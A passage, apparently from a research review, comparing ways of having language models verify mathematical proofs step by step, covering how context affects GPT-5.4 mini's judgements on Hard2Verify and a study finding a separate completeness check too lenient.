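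Barkallah and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of context. They had GPT-5.4 mini judge the Hard2Verify solutions in three ways: each step with only the problem, each step with the full solution, and all the steps in one call. Precision and recall were both lower when the model judged a step alone than when it also saw the full solution. Part of this difference comes from the labeling, because Hard2Verify counts steps that depend on an earlier error as incorrect, and a model that sees only one step can't detect the dependence.

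Judging each step separately with the full solution in view produced fewer false alarms than judging all the steps in a single call, but missed more errors. It took six rounds, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many incorrect steps as the single call. The test shows that context helps a model judge steps. It doesn't measure how well a model detects flaws that leave every step correct, since Hard2Verify assigns every flaw to a numbered step.

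For their test on research proofs, Barkallah and colleagues added a preliminary check that the proof addresses the assigned problem. Both methods they compared included this check, so the results don't show how much it helped.

A separate check for completeness can also be too lenient. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a verifier that checks the final answer and, separately, whether the reasoning justifies it. The researchers compared it with GPT-5.4, which judged each solution with a single prompt. They inspected the 17 solutions on which the two disagreed and found that GPT-5.4 was right about 13. In 10 cases, the completeness check had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Most of these solutions used a method that could plausibly have led to a full proof. GPT-5.4 may have been the stronger judge, so these cases don't show that a single prompt is better than separate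 checks.
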